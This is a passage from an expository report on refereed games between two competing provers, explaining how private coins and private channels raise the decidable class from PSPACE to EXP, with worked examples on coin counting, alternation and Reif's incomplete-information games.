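# Refereed games with private coins: how hidden information takes two competing provers from PSPACE to EXP

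## The referee, the two provers and the complexity classes

A refereed game is a procedure for deciding a yes-or-no question. A judge with modest computing power questions two experts who have unlimited computing power and argue for opposite answers. Complexity theorists, who sort problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, use these games to measure how hard a question the judge can settle when one expert is wrong and will say anything to win. If both experts hear everything, the judge can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. If the judge questions each expert in private, over many exchanges, the judge can settle exactly the problems in EXP, which most theorists believe is a larger class.

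### The model

All three parties receive the same string x, called the common input. The question is whether x belongs to a given language L, which is a set of strings. For example, L could be the set of all chess positions, on boards of any size, from which White can force a win. The referee, often called the verifier, is a randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, where n is the length of x. The yes-prover argues that x is in L, and the no-prover argues that it is not. The provers have unlimited computing power, so either could search every line of play from a chess position, which the referee has far too little time to do.

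The provers do not talk to each other. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) describes each prover as sending its moves to the referee over a private channel, so neither sees what passes between the referee and the other. The referee may pass on as much of one prover's message as it likes. If it forwards every message to both provers, the transcript is open and the provers have what game theorists call perfect information. Otherwise at least one prover must move without knowing everything that has happened, and the game is one of imperfect information.

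The referee also tosses coins, which are public if the provers can see them and private if they can't. A referee with private coins can draw two related questions and send one to each prover over private channels, so that neither prover knows for certain what the other received. Private coins are separate from private channels, since a referee can hide its coins even when both provers read every message.

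In each round, the referee sends one question to each prover in parallel and receives their answers. A polynomial-time referee can hold at most polynomially many rounds and read answers of at most polynomial length. At the end it computes a verdict, accepting if the yes-prover wins and rejecting if the no-prover wins.

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) introduced competing provers in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, starting from a problem about unreliable communication. A weak verifier consults an honest, all-powerful oracle, but an adversary can block or alter the messages between them. Some fraction of the messages arrives intact, so a verifier that repeats its question often enough will receive at least one correct answer, but it must then work out which one is correct. Feige and his co-authors observed that this is essentially the same as questioning several oracles of which at least one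 is honest and at least one cheats. They compared the verifier to a judge with little time who has to extract the facts of a case from two lawyers who know it thoroughly.

Their main theorem showed that such a verifier can decide exactly the languages in PSPACE when messages are broadcast and the cheater sees the honest message before sending its own. They left open whether a verifier could do better if it had private coins and could address each oracle separately, and they named this as the most promising direction. Most of the later theory developed from that question. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, restated the model in game-theoretic terms, with two players, a referee and a common input, and called it a "polynomially definable game system".

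### The value of a game and the two acceptance rules

For each input x, the referee's program fixes a game Gₓ between the two provers. A prover may follow a fixed plan, a pure strategy, or draw its plan at random from a probability distribution, a mixed strategy. Write A for a mixed strategy of the yes-prover, B for a mixed strategy of the no-prover, and p(A, B) for the probability that the referee accepts when the provers use them. The probability runs over the referee's coins and the provers' own random choices. The value of the game is the acceptance probability under optimal play on both sides:

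value(Gₓ) = max over A of min over B of p(A, B) = min over B of max over A of p(A, B).

The two expressions are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so it does not matter which prover must commit to its mixed strategy first, as long as the random draw stays secret.

For a game of one round the probability is an explicit sum. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, writes it for teams of provers and for the chance of rejection. With a single prover on each side, and for the chance of acceptance, it becomes

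p(A, B) = Σ π(i, j) · A(k | i) · B(l | j) · v(i, j, k, l).

Here π(i, j) is the probability that the referee's coins produce question i for the yes-prover and question j for the no-prover. A(k | i) is the probability that the yes-prover answers k to question i, and B(l | j) is the probability that the no-prover answers l to question j. The last factor, v, is 1 if the referee accepts after those questions and answers and 0 if it rejects, and the sum runs over all questions and answers. Because the channels are private, A depends only on i and B only on j, although π may strongly correlate the two questions.

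A referee decides a language if the value separates the inputs in L from the rest, and the literature uses two standards of separation. In the exact model,

- if x is in L, then value(Gₓ) ≥ 1/2;
- if x is not in L, then value(Gₓ) < 1/2.

In the bounded-error model, which Feigenbaum calls the approximate model,

- if x is in L, then value(Gₓ) ≥ 2/3;
- if x is not in L, then value(Gₓ) ≤ 1/3.

The second standard restricts the design of the referee, because no input may produce a game with a value between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose each prover sends one bit and the referee accepts if the bits agree. Each prover does best to toss a fair coin, and the value is exactly 1/2. This counts as a yes under the exact rule, but a referee that sets up such a game on any input violates the bounded-error rule.

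An observer who watched optimal provers play a few dozen times could usually tell a value of 2/3 from a value of 1/3, but would need on the order of 4ⁿ plays to tell 1/2 from 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ. In the exact model, a verdict can therefore depend on a difference that nobody could detect by running the game a feasible number of times, which is one reason to treat the model's results with some care.

### Five complexity classes

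Five classes are enough to state the results.

- P contains the problems that an ordinary deterministic algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a proof of polynomial length that such an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXP contains the problems that a deterministic algorithm solves in time 2 to the power p(n), for some polynomial p.
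- NEXP stands to EXP as NP stands to P: the proofs may be exponentially long, and the check may take exponential time.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. Complete problems are the hardest in their class, and many of the complete problems for PSPACE and EXP are games.

The standard example of a PSPACE problem, which Feigenbaum calls Q3SAT, asks whether a logical formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Such a formula says that there is a value for x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value for x₃, and so on, that satisfies a given condition. This can be treated as a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables and tries to satisfy the condition, while the other sets the "for every" variables and tries to prevent that. The formula is true exactly when the first player can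 always win. Both players see every move, and the game ends after one move per variable.

One EXP-complete problem close to the present subject concerns two-player zero-sum games. Such a game is a table of payoffs in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. A small circuit can describe an exponentially large table by computing any single entry on request. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed that computing the exact value of a game described this way is EXP-complete, and Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues discuss the problem in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 19* lists more familiar examples, including checkers, chess and Go, which become EXP-complete on boards of arbitrary size, where play can last for exponentially many moves.

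Each of the five classes contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP.

PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomially many bits of memory has only exponentially many possible states, and it can't repeat a state without looping forever.

Few of these inclusions are known to be strict. P and EXP differ, which follows from the time hierarchy theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. So P differs from PSPACE, or PSPACE differs from EXP, or both, but nobody has proved either one. When one kind of refereed game decides PSPACE and another decides EXP, the second is more powerful only if PSPACE and EXP differ, as nearly all complexity theorists believe they do.

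Whether PSPACE differs from EXP remained an open question after the autumn of 2026, when AI systems settled many open problems in the field. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. The next day the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that none of them brings us closer to resolving P versus NP. He also describes PSPACE ≠ NEXP as something theorists believe. A proof that PSPACE differs from EXP would have settled that as well, since EXP lies inside NEXP.

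Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The new algorithm is faster than that but still far from polynomial, and Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that it does not give subexponential algorithms for all of NP. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes this problem as a long-standing "warmup" for proving P ≠ NP. None of these results separates PSPACE from EXP.

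### What each kind of game decides

The table assumes provers with perfect recall, who never forget what they have seen or done.

| What each prover sees | Rounds | Acceptance rule | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message (open transcript) | polynomially many | exact or bounded-error | PSPACE |
| Only its own exchange with the referee | one | bounded-error | PSPACE |
| Only its own exchange with the referee | polynomially many | bounded-error | EXP |
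| Only its own exchange with the referee | one | exact | EXP |

The first row comes from a 1981 result by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer. As Feigenbaum recounts, they showed that open games of polynomial length with a deterministic referee decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz later proved that giving the referee private coins does not take these games beyond PSPACE, as long as both provers can read every message.

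The second row and the harder half of the third come from a 1997 paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (Gutoski and Watrous, 2004) recounts that Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo had already proved the other half, that games with private channels never go beyond EXP. The class in the third row is called RG, for refereed games, so the result is written RG = EXP. The fourth row is due to Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, and it holds even if the referee asks nothing and each prover makes just one move.

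Writers often confuse the second and fourth rows, which both concern a single round with private channels and differ only in the acceptance rule. One round gives EXP with an exact threshold but PSPACE with bounded error, so the statement that "one round gives EXP" is true for bounded error only if PSPACE equals EXP. With polynomially many rounds, both rules give EXP.

A referee with a single untrusted prover can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if it may ask polynomially many questions. With two provers who cooperate but cannot communicate with each other, it can decide every problem in NEXP in one round. With two competing provers who each talk to it privately, it can decide the problems in EXP, which lies between PSPACE and NEXP.

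### Rounds and turns

Papers on refereed games measure length in different units, so the same theorem can look like two different ones. This report follows Kol and Raz (2014), *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, in counting the questions to the provers followed by their replies as one round. Gutoski's 2010 paper counts turns, where a turn is a set of messages in one direction, so a one-round game has two turns.

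The Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue, follows the second convention. Its entry for RG(2) calls the class "two-turn (one-round)" and specifies that the messages travel in parallel, so the referee cannot base one prover's question on the other's answer. A game that allows this is a different model, even though each prover still gets one question and gives one answer. The catalogue also has a class RG(1), in which the provers each send the referee one message and the referee sends them nothing.

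In 2004, Gutoski and Watrous used "turn" for a question together with its answer, so their theorem that games with one parallel turn for each prover decide PSPACE is the same as Gutoski's later theorem about two turns. Feigenbaum's survey uses "round" in open games for a single move by one player, with the yes-prover moving in the odd rounds and the no-prover in the even ones.

The choice between counting turns and counting rounds matters most for games of intermediate length. Gutoski lists the power of games with any constant number of turns, from three up, as an open problem. A game of two full rounds has four turns, so it falls in this range. Games in this range can decide every problem in PSPACE and no problem outside EXP.

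## Why an open transcript keeps the game in PSPACE

When both provers read every message and speak in turn, a refereed game is much like chess with a limited number of moves. A computer can find the winner by searching every line of play, which takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. This remains true when the referee tosses coins, even if neither prover sees them.

### Alternation and the formula game

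In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied open games as a kind of computer. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next steps, and it accepts if at least one sequence of steps ends in acceptance. They called this kind of branch existential and added universal branches, at which the machine accepts only if every next step leads to acceptance. The yes-prover in effect chooses at the existential branches and the no-prover at the universal ones. Alternating polynomial time is the class of problems that such machines decide in polynomially many steps.

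A small quantified formula shows the game at work:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ : (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The yes-prover sets x₁, the no-prover sets x₂, and the yes-prover sets x₃ after seeing x₂. The yes-prover wins by making x₁ true and then setting x₃ to the opposite of x₂, so the formula is true. If the yes-prover had to set x₃ before the no-prover set x₂, the no-prover could set x₂ equal to x₃ and make one of the last two clauses false.

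Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE. To see why open games can decide everything in PSPACE, consider a machine whose entire configuration, including its memory, fits in 100 bits. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, so if it accepts, it does so within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The yes-prover claims that the machine accepts and names the configuration halfway through the computation. The no-prover picks the half it disputes, the yes-prover names the midpoint of that half, and so on. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false at every stage, and the no-prover can always pick a false one. After about 100 halvings, only a single step is in dispute, and the referee checks it. In general, the number of halvings is proportional to the memory S, and each midpoint takes about S symbols to write down, so the game takes time proportional to S².

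Feige and colleagues extended this contest to a larger panel of experts, only one of whom needs to be honest. The referee asks each expert who wins a given PSPACE-complete game. If two disagree, the referee has them play the game against each other, discards the loser and repeats the process with the rest. An honest expert picks the winning side and plays it perfectly, so it never loses.

### Searching the game in polynomial memory

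The other half of the theorem is that a machine with polynomial memory can find the winner of any such game. The possible lines of play form a tree, with a branch for each move and a leaf for each finished game. A depth-first search follows one line to its leaf, records the result, steps back to the last choice and tries the next move. The yes-prover wins from a position where it moves if it wins on any of the branches, and from a position where the no-prover moves only if it wins on all of them.

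For a formula with 100 variables, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, but the search stores only the 100 moves of the current line of play and the best result so far at each level. When it finishes a branch, it keeps the result and reuses the space.

The PSPACE bound depends on the limit on the game's length. Chandra and colleagues also proved that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit decide exactly the problems in EXP. Chess and Go on boards of arbitrary size correspond to this case, and a polynomial-time referee can't follow such a game to the end.

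### Playing against chance

In Papadimitriou's (1983) "games against nature", the yes-prover moves as before, but coin tosses determine the no-prover's moves. The acceptance rule is the exact one, with a threshold of 1/2.

In the formula above, suppose a coin decides x₂. If the yes-prover makes x₁ true, it still wins with certainty. If it makes x₁ false, it wins exactly when x₂ comes up true, which has probability 1/2, whereas a hostile no-prover would always make it lose. The only change to the search is that it averages over the branches wherever chance moves, so it still runs in polynomial memory. Papadimitriou also proved the converse, that games against nature decide every problem in PSPACE, so the yes-prover's problem is as hard against a random opponent as against a perfect one.

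The Arthur-Merlin games of László Babai and Shlomo Moran are the same except that they use the bounded-error rule. It was far from obvious that such games could still decide everything in PSPACE. *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of course notes on the theorem, dates the main steps of the proof to November 27 (Noam Nisan), December 13 (Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan) and December 26, 1989 (Adi Shamir). *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) gives the final result, where IP is the class of problems that a referee with a single untrusted prover can decide.

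The central tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets a referee check the sum of exponentially many terms. Suppose the prover claims that the formula (x₁ or x₂) has exactly 3 satisfying assignments. The referee rewrites the formula as the polynomial F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The referee does all arithmetic modulo a large prime p. The prover must send the polynomial g(t) = F(0, t) + F(1, t), which is t + 1. The referee checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3, draws a random number r below p, and checks that F(0, r) + F(1, r) equals g(r).

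A prover who claims 4 assignments must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it cannot send the true g, t + 1. It might send 2t + 1 instead, but this agrees with t + 1 only at t = 0, so the referee catches the lie unless it draws r = 0, which has probability 1/p. With n variables, the protocol repeats this step, removing one variable each time, and the referee accepts a false claim with probability at most dn/p, where d is the degree of the polynomial. This probability is tiny because p is larger than 2ⁿ.

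To handle a quantified formula, the referee replaces each "there is" with a sum over the values 0 and 1 and each "for every" with a product over the same values. The formula is true exactly when the resulting number is not zero. Each product can double the degree of the polynomials, so repeated products could make them too long to send. To prevent this, the protocol lowers the degree of every remaining variable to 1 after each quantifier. This doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, because x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

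The referee's messages in this protocol are random numbers, and it keeps none of its random choices secret. The conference version of Shamir's paper, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), notes that its proofs use only public coins.

A refereed game with public coins and an open transcript combines the two kinds of opponent. The search takes the maximum where the yes-prover moves, the minimum where the no-prover moves, and the average where the referee tosses coins. These games can decide everything in PSPACE because they include the formula game, and the search shows that they can't decide anything more.

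### Secret coins on an open transcript

When the referee hides its coins, both provers still read every message and speak in turn, but neither knows the results of the tosses. The search can no longer average over the referee's next toss, because one message may reveal a little about many coins, and a coin tossed at the start may not matter until the verdict. Feige and colleagues solved this problem by counting coin strings.

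Suppose the referee tosses all its coins at the start and keeps the resulting string s, of length m. This is no restriction, because it can leave part of the string unused until it needs it. Once s is fixed, the referee's program determines its next message from the messages so far. A complete transcript τ lists every message that the referee and the provers sent, in order. Let N(τ) be the number of coin strings that meet two conditions:

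- a referee with those coins, on receiving the prover messages in τ, would have sent exactly the referee messages in τ;
- it would then accept.

For an unfinished transcript h, define N(h) by working back from the leaves:

- if the referee moves next, N(h) is the sum of N(hq) over all messages q;
- if the yes-prover moves next, N(h) is the maximum of N(ha) over all answers a;
- if the no-prover moves next, N(h) is the minimum of N(hb) over all answers b.

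The value of the game is N(empty transcript) / 2ᵐ.

The counts add up at the referee's moves because each coin string that fits h leads to exactly one next message. Let C(h) be the number of coin strings that fit h, whether or not they lead to acceptance. C(h) depends only on the referee's program and the messages in h. To a prover choosing an answer at h, these C(h) strings are all equally likely, so the chance of acceptance under best play from h is N(h)/C(h). A prover's answer does not change which strings fit, so taking the maximum or minimum of the counts picks the answer with the best chance for that prover.

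Both provers have read the same transcript, so they also assign the same probabilities to the hidden coins. They don't strictly have perfect information, because they can't see the coins, but neither knows anything the other doesn't. Each can therefore choose its best move at one position without considering what it would do at any other, as in chess, and neither gains anything by randomizing.

A depth-first search computes all this in polynomial memory. At each leaf, it runs the referee's program on all 2ᵐ coin strings, reusing the same space, and counts the strings that fit the transcript and make the referee accept. It stores one message number and one running count for each level of the current path. A count never exceeds 2ᵐ, so it fits in m + 1 bits. If p(n) bounds the referee's running time, the tree has depth at most 3p(n) and the search needs memory proportional to p(n)². The tree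 includes nonsensical messages because a machine with polynomial memory can't determine which messages might help a prover with unlimited power. Any message the referee would never send has a count of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum.

The search computes the value exactly, as a whole number divided by 2ᵐ, so it can apply either the exact threshold or the bounded-error rule, and the class is PSPACE under both.

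### A game with four coin strings

The referee tosses two coins to draw a secret number from 1 to 4, then tells both provers whether the number is 4. The yes-prover names a cut k from 0 to 4, which divides the numbers into a low group (up to k) and a high group (above k). The no-prover hears the cut and picks one of the groups, and the referee accepts if the secret number is in it.

| Announcement | Cut k | Accepting strings if the no-prover picks low | Accepting strings if it picks high | Minimum |
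|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not 4" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "not 4" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "not 4" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "not 4" | 3 or 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "4" | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "4" | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After "not 4", the yes-prover's best move is to cut at 1 or 2, which guarantees a count of 1. After "4", every cut gives 0. The counts sum to 1, and dividing by the four coin strings gives a value of 1/4. Ordinary probabilities give the same answer, since the announcement is "not 4" with probability 3/4 and the yes-prover then wins with probability 1/3, and 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

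If the referee announced the number itself, the no-prover would always pick the group without it, and the value would be 0. Secret coins can therefore change the value of a particular game, but computing that value is still in PSPACE, so they don't enlarge the class of problems that open games decide.

### One prover and private coins

The same question had already come up for a single prover, where private coins seem very useful. A well-known example is the proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the points of one turns it into the other. The referee secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the copy could equally have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess.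 The test no longer works if the prover sees the coins, because they reveal which graph the referee picked.

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, nevertheless showed that a referee can always use public coins instead. In the graph example, take two graphs with n points and no symmetries. Each has n! distinct relabelled copies, so there are 2·n! copies in all if the graphs are not isomorphic and only n! if they are. To test which is the case with public coins, the referee publishes a random hash function, which sorts all possible graphs into bins, and a random bin. It then asks the prover for a relabelled copy of either graph that falls in that bin. With a suitable number of bins, the prover is markedly more likely to succeed if there are 2·n! copies than if there are n!.

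As *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* (Leshkowitz, 2017) explains, the general proof applies this idea to coin strings. The prover now argues that many strings, rather than one secret string, lead to acceptance. In each round, it groups the original referee's possible messages by roughly how many accepting strings support each one. The two parties then sample a message from the heaviest group and continue with a claim about the remaining strings. This turns a t-round protocol into a public-coin protocol with at most t + 2 rounds.

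This proof and that of Feige and colleagues both count accepting coin strings, but they use the count differently. With a single prover, the depth-first search no longer takes a minimum, and it shows that IP lies inside PSPACE. Together with Shamir's public-coin proofs, this shows that private coins don't enlarge IP. Three years before Shamir's theorem, Goldwasser and Sipser had already shown how to convert private coins to public ones while keeping the number of rounds almost unchanged. Preserving the number of rounds matters most for short protocols like the one for graphs.

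Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, point out that the conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. This increase doesn't matter in a model where provers have unlimited computing power. The conversion also uses many more coins. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, found another conversion that needs only a constant factor more coins than the original protocol, but it does not preserve the number of rounds. If the original protocol uses r coins, the new one takes on the order of r / log r rounds.

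### Reading a few bits of an open debate

In the games so far, the referee reads the whole transcript. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proved that a constant number of bits is enough. The two provers write out an open debate of polynomial length. The referee then tosses a number of coins proportional to log n, and the coins and the input alone determine which bits it reads. Such referees still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. They always accept true inputs if the yes-prover plays well, and they accept false inputs with probability at most 1/2 if the no-prover plays well.

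This works because the provers write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads each move over many bits, so a few random samples reveal something about the whole move. The construction starts from a debate in which the referee needs only a constant number of whole rounds. The provers encode every move, and the yes-prover adds a last message containing a proof that the original referee would have accepted the decoded moves. The referee can spot-check this proof. The no-prover might try to spoil the debate by writing strings that aren't valid encodings, so the yes-prover may instead prove that its opponent did this. The method for checking such proofs from a few bits comes from the PCP theorem of Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, where it is used for ordinary proofs of problems in NP.

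The referee tosses its coins after the provers have finished, so the provers debate without knowing which bits it will read. The coins are secret but the transcript is open, so counting coin strings again shows that the game can't go beyond PSPACE.

One application is showing that some problems are hard even to approximate. With so few coins there are only polynomially many coin strings, and each one gives a test on a constant number of bits. Writing these tests as clauses produces a quantified formula. The yes-prover can satisfy every clause when the input is true, but the no-prover can keep a fixed fraction of them unsatisfied when it is false. Even roughly estimating how many clauses the yes-prover can guarantee to satisfy is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

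In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that the class is still PSPACE when one of the debaters only tosses coins. They used this to show that the best chance of winning a solitaire version of mah-jongg, with the hidden tiles in random order, is PSPACE-hard to estimate even within a factor of nᶜ for some constant c.

### Where the provers must see the same messages

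The counting argument depends on what each prover has heard before it speaks. Feige and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the honest prover always speaks last. Each prover could send a single bit, and the referee could accept if the bits differ. The honest prover would read the liar's bit and choose its own to make the verdict correct, so the referee could settle any yes-or-no question. No referee can arrange this order, because it doesn't know which prover is honest. In the counting argument, the order depends on which side each prover argues for, and the yes-prover goes first.

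In the game with four coin strings, hiding the yes-prover's message from the no-prover raises the value from 1/4 to 1/2. The no-prover now picks a group without hearing the cut, and the other rules stay the same. The yes-prover can toss a fair coin to decide whether to put all the numbers in the low group or all of them in the high group, and it then wins half the time whichever group the no-prover picks. The no-prover can keep it from winning more often by also tossing a fair coin to pick a group, because exactly one group contains the secret number.

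The recursion would still give 1/4, which is now wrong. It lets the no-prover pick "low" after a cut at 1 and "high" after a cut at 3, but a no-prover who has not heard the cut can't tell these positions apart and must play the same way in both. Its best choice at one position then depends on how likely it is to be at the other, which depends on the yes-prover's strategy, so a search can no longer evaluate the positions one at a time. Private channels can create such dependencies throughout the game, and over polynomially many rounds these allow the referee to decide every problem in EXP.

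## Hidden positions without chance: private and multi-person alternation

Computer scientists studied games with hidden moves more than a decade before anyone placed a referee with secret coins between two provers. These earlier games involve no chance, and the question is whether a player has a sure win, a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does. Hiding moves from a player makes very long games much harder to solve, but games of polynomial length stay in PSPACE. Without chance, a game of polynomial length can go beyond PSPACE only if the yes-prover is a team whose members see different information.

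### Private and blind machines

*Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information* (Jones, 1977) studies a game in which players move one token around a graph. If the players can see the token, a computer can find the winner in polynomial time. Finding the winner of the blindfold version takes polynomial memory and probably far more than polynomial time.

Reif turned hidden moves into a general model of computation in *Universal games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1979), whose journal version is *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984). A private alternating machine is an alternating machine that hides some of its memory from the yes-prover. At an existential branch, the yes-prover must make the same move after any two histories that look the same to it. The machine accepts if the yes-prover has a strategy that always wins under this restriction.

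In a blind alternating machine, the no-prover can't change anything the yes-prover can see, so the yes-prover learns nothing from its opponent's moves. *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2014) compares private alternation to a debate with a deaf prover, whose opponent decides which messages to write on a board.

The model has two further rules, which Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, state as axioms:

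- a player's move cannot change any part of the position that the player can't see;
- if two positions look the same to a player who is about to move, they must offer moves that also look the same.

### Tracking the possible positions

A game with three cups in a row shows how to reason about such games. The no-prover hides a ball under one of the cups. On each turn the yes-prover lifts a cup and wins if the ball is there. Otherwise the no-prover secretly moves the ball to a neighbouring cup.

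At the start the ball could be anywhere, so the set of possible positions is {1, 2, 3}. The yes-prover lifts cup 2. If the ball isn't there, the set shrinks to {1, 3}. Cup 2 is the only neighbour of either end cup, so the no-prover must move the ball there. The set becomes {2}, and the yes-prover wins by lifting cup 2 again.

Reif's algorithm does the same for any game of this kind. As *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* (2015) sets it out, the algorithm keeps a set P of all positions that fit what the yes-prover has seen, and repeats three steps:

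1. It lists every position that one move can reach from some position in P.
2. It lets the player whose turn it is choose what the yes-prover will see next.
3. It discards the listed positions that don't match this choice, and the rest become the new P.

A player who can't move loses. The algorithm therefore rejects if the yes-prover is to move and would be stuck at some position in P, and it accepts if the no-prover is to move and would be stuck at every position in P.

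Without the second axiom, the algorithm can give a wrong answer. Suppose the no-prover secretly puts the yes-prover in one of two rooms that look alike. The only door in the first room is red and leads to a win, while the only door in the second is blue and leads to a loss. The algorithm would let the yes-prover choose "red", discard the second room because it has no red door, and report a sure win, even though the no-prover can win by using the second room. The axiom rules out this game because it requires both rooms to have doors of the same colours.

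Once the sets replace the original positions, nothing is hidden, and an algorithm can solve the game like any open one, by starting from the finished positions and working backwards. This takes time polynomial in the number of positions, which in the new game is the number of sets. A game with S bits of memory has up to 2^S positions and therefore up to 2^(2^S) sets of positions. With 10 bits, that is 1,024 positions and about 10³⁰⁸ sets. Solving the game on sets therefore takes doubly exponential time, 2^(2^(cS)) for some constant c.

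Blind games are easier because the yes-prover has nothing to react to. Its strategy is a fixed list of moves, such as "cup 2, cup 2". An algorithm can guess the list one move at a time and store only the current set of possible positions, which takes about 2^S bits. Savitch's theorem removes the guessing but squares the memory, so exponential memory is enough.

Reif and Peterson gave both bounds for any S of at least log n, and Reif proved that they can't be substantially improved. The table lists the problems that each kind of machine decides. EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable in exponential memory, and 2EXP contains those solvable in doubly exponential time.

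| Memory of the game | Open | Blind | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | P | PSPACE | EXP |
| polynomial in n | EXP | EXPSPACE | 2EXP |

Jones's game belongs in the first row, because recording the token's position on a graph with n points takes only about log n bits. The time hierarchy theorem separates EXP from 2EXP, so in long games with polynomial memory, hidden information provably makes the problem harder.

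Demaine's *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014) illustrates the second row with a game called Peek. Two players slide plates with holes in and out of a stack, and the first to line up a hole through the whole stack wins. Finding the winner is EXP-complete if the players see all the plates, 2EXP-complete if a barrier hides some of them, and EXPSPACE-complete if it hides all of one player's plates from the other.

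Hidden messages help even a machine with constant memory. Demirci and his co-authors recount that such a machine decides only the regular languages, a very simple class, if the debate is open. If the no-prover can hide messages, the machine decides everything solvable in time 2^(cn). It can use its position in the input as extra memory, and n positions give about 2ⁿ sets of possible positions. The co-authors also found that with a constant number of coin tosses, these machines decide the problems in the first row of the table, if some fixed error below 1/2 is acceptable.

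### Why short games stay in PSPACE

The jumps in the table depend on games that can last exponentially many moves or more. A refereed game ends after polynomially many rounds. With this limit, hidden moves alone add no computational power, as long as there is a single yes-prover with perfect recall and the question is whether that prover has a sure win.

Suppose the no-prover secretly picks a number from 1 to 4. The yes-prover may ask two questions of the form "Is it greater than k?", which the no-prover must answer truthfully, and then has to name the number. The yes-prover has a sure win if this statement is true:

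∃ question 1 ∀ answer 1 ∃ question 2 ∀ answer 2 ∃ guess : every number that fits both answers equals the guess.

The statement is true, since each question can halve the range. The hidden number does not appear until the end, so the no-prover might as well put off choosing it and give any answers that still fit at least one number.

The same idea works for every game of polynomial length. An algorithm alternates over the yes-prover's actions and observations: there is a first action such that for every observation there is a second action, and so on. At the end, it goes through every complete history of hidden moves that fits these actions and observations, and checks that the yes-prover wins in each. If no history fits, the no-prover has produced an impossible observation, and the yes-prover wins by default.

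The yes-prover has a sure-win strategy in the original game exactly when it has a winning strategy in the alternating version. If it follows a sure-win strategy from the original game, every history that fits the final record could have arisen under that strategy, so the yes-prover wins in all of them. Conversely, a winning strategy in the alternating version uses only the yes-prover's own actions and observations, so the yes-prover can follow it in the original game too. The alternation and the final check both have polynomial length, so a depth-first search can carry them out in polynomial memory.

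The exponential jump disappears in short games because the record of actions and observations completely describes the set of possible positions, so the algorithm can regenerate those positions one at a time. In a long game, the algorithm has to write down the whole set.

How much the no-prover knows makes no difference. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) explains this with a lemma of Hansen and colleagues. When there is no chance and the yes-prover has fixed a pure strategy, each plan of the no-prover leads to exactly one line of play. If a fully informed no-prover can reach a line where it wins, a less informed one can reach the same line by planning those moves in advance.

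Coins don't help either if they affect only the verdict. Demirci and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time verifier who silently reads the debate and tosses coins still decides only PSPACE, even if the no-prover hides messages from the yes-prover. For each complete history, an algorithm can count the coin strings that lead to acceptance. The referee in a refereed game can do more, because its secret coins also determine what it asks each prover.

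### Teams with divided information

*Multiple-person alternation* (Peterson and Reif, 1979) extended private alternation to teams. Members of a team win or lose together, but they may see different parts of the position and can't share what they know.

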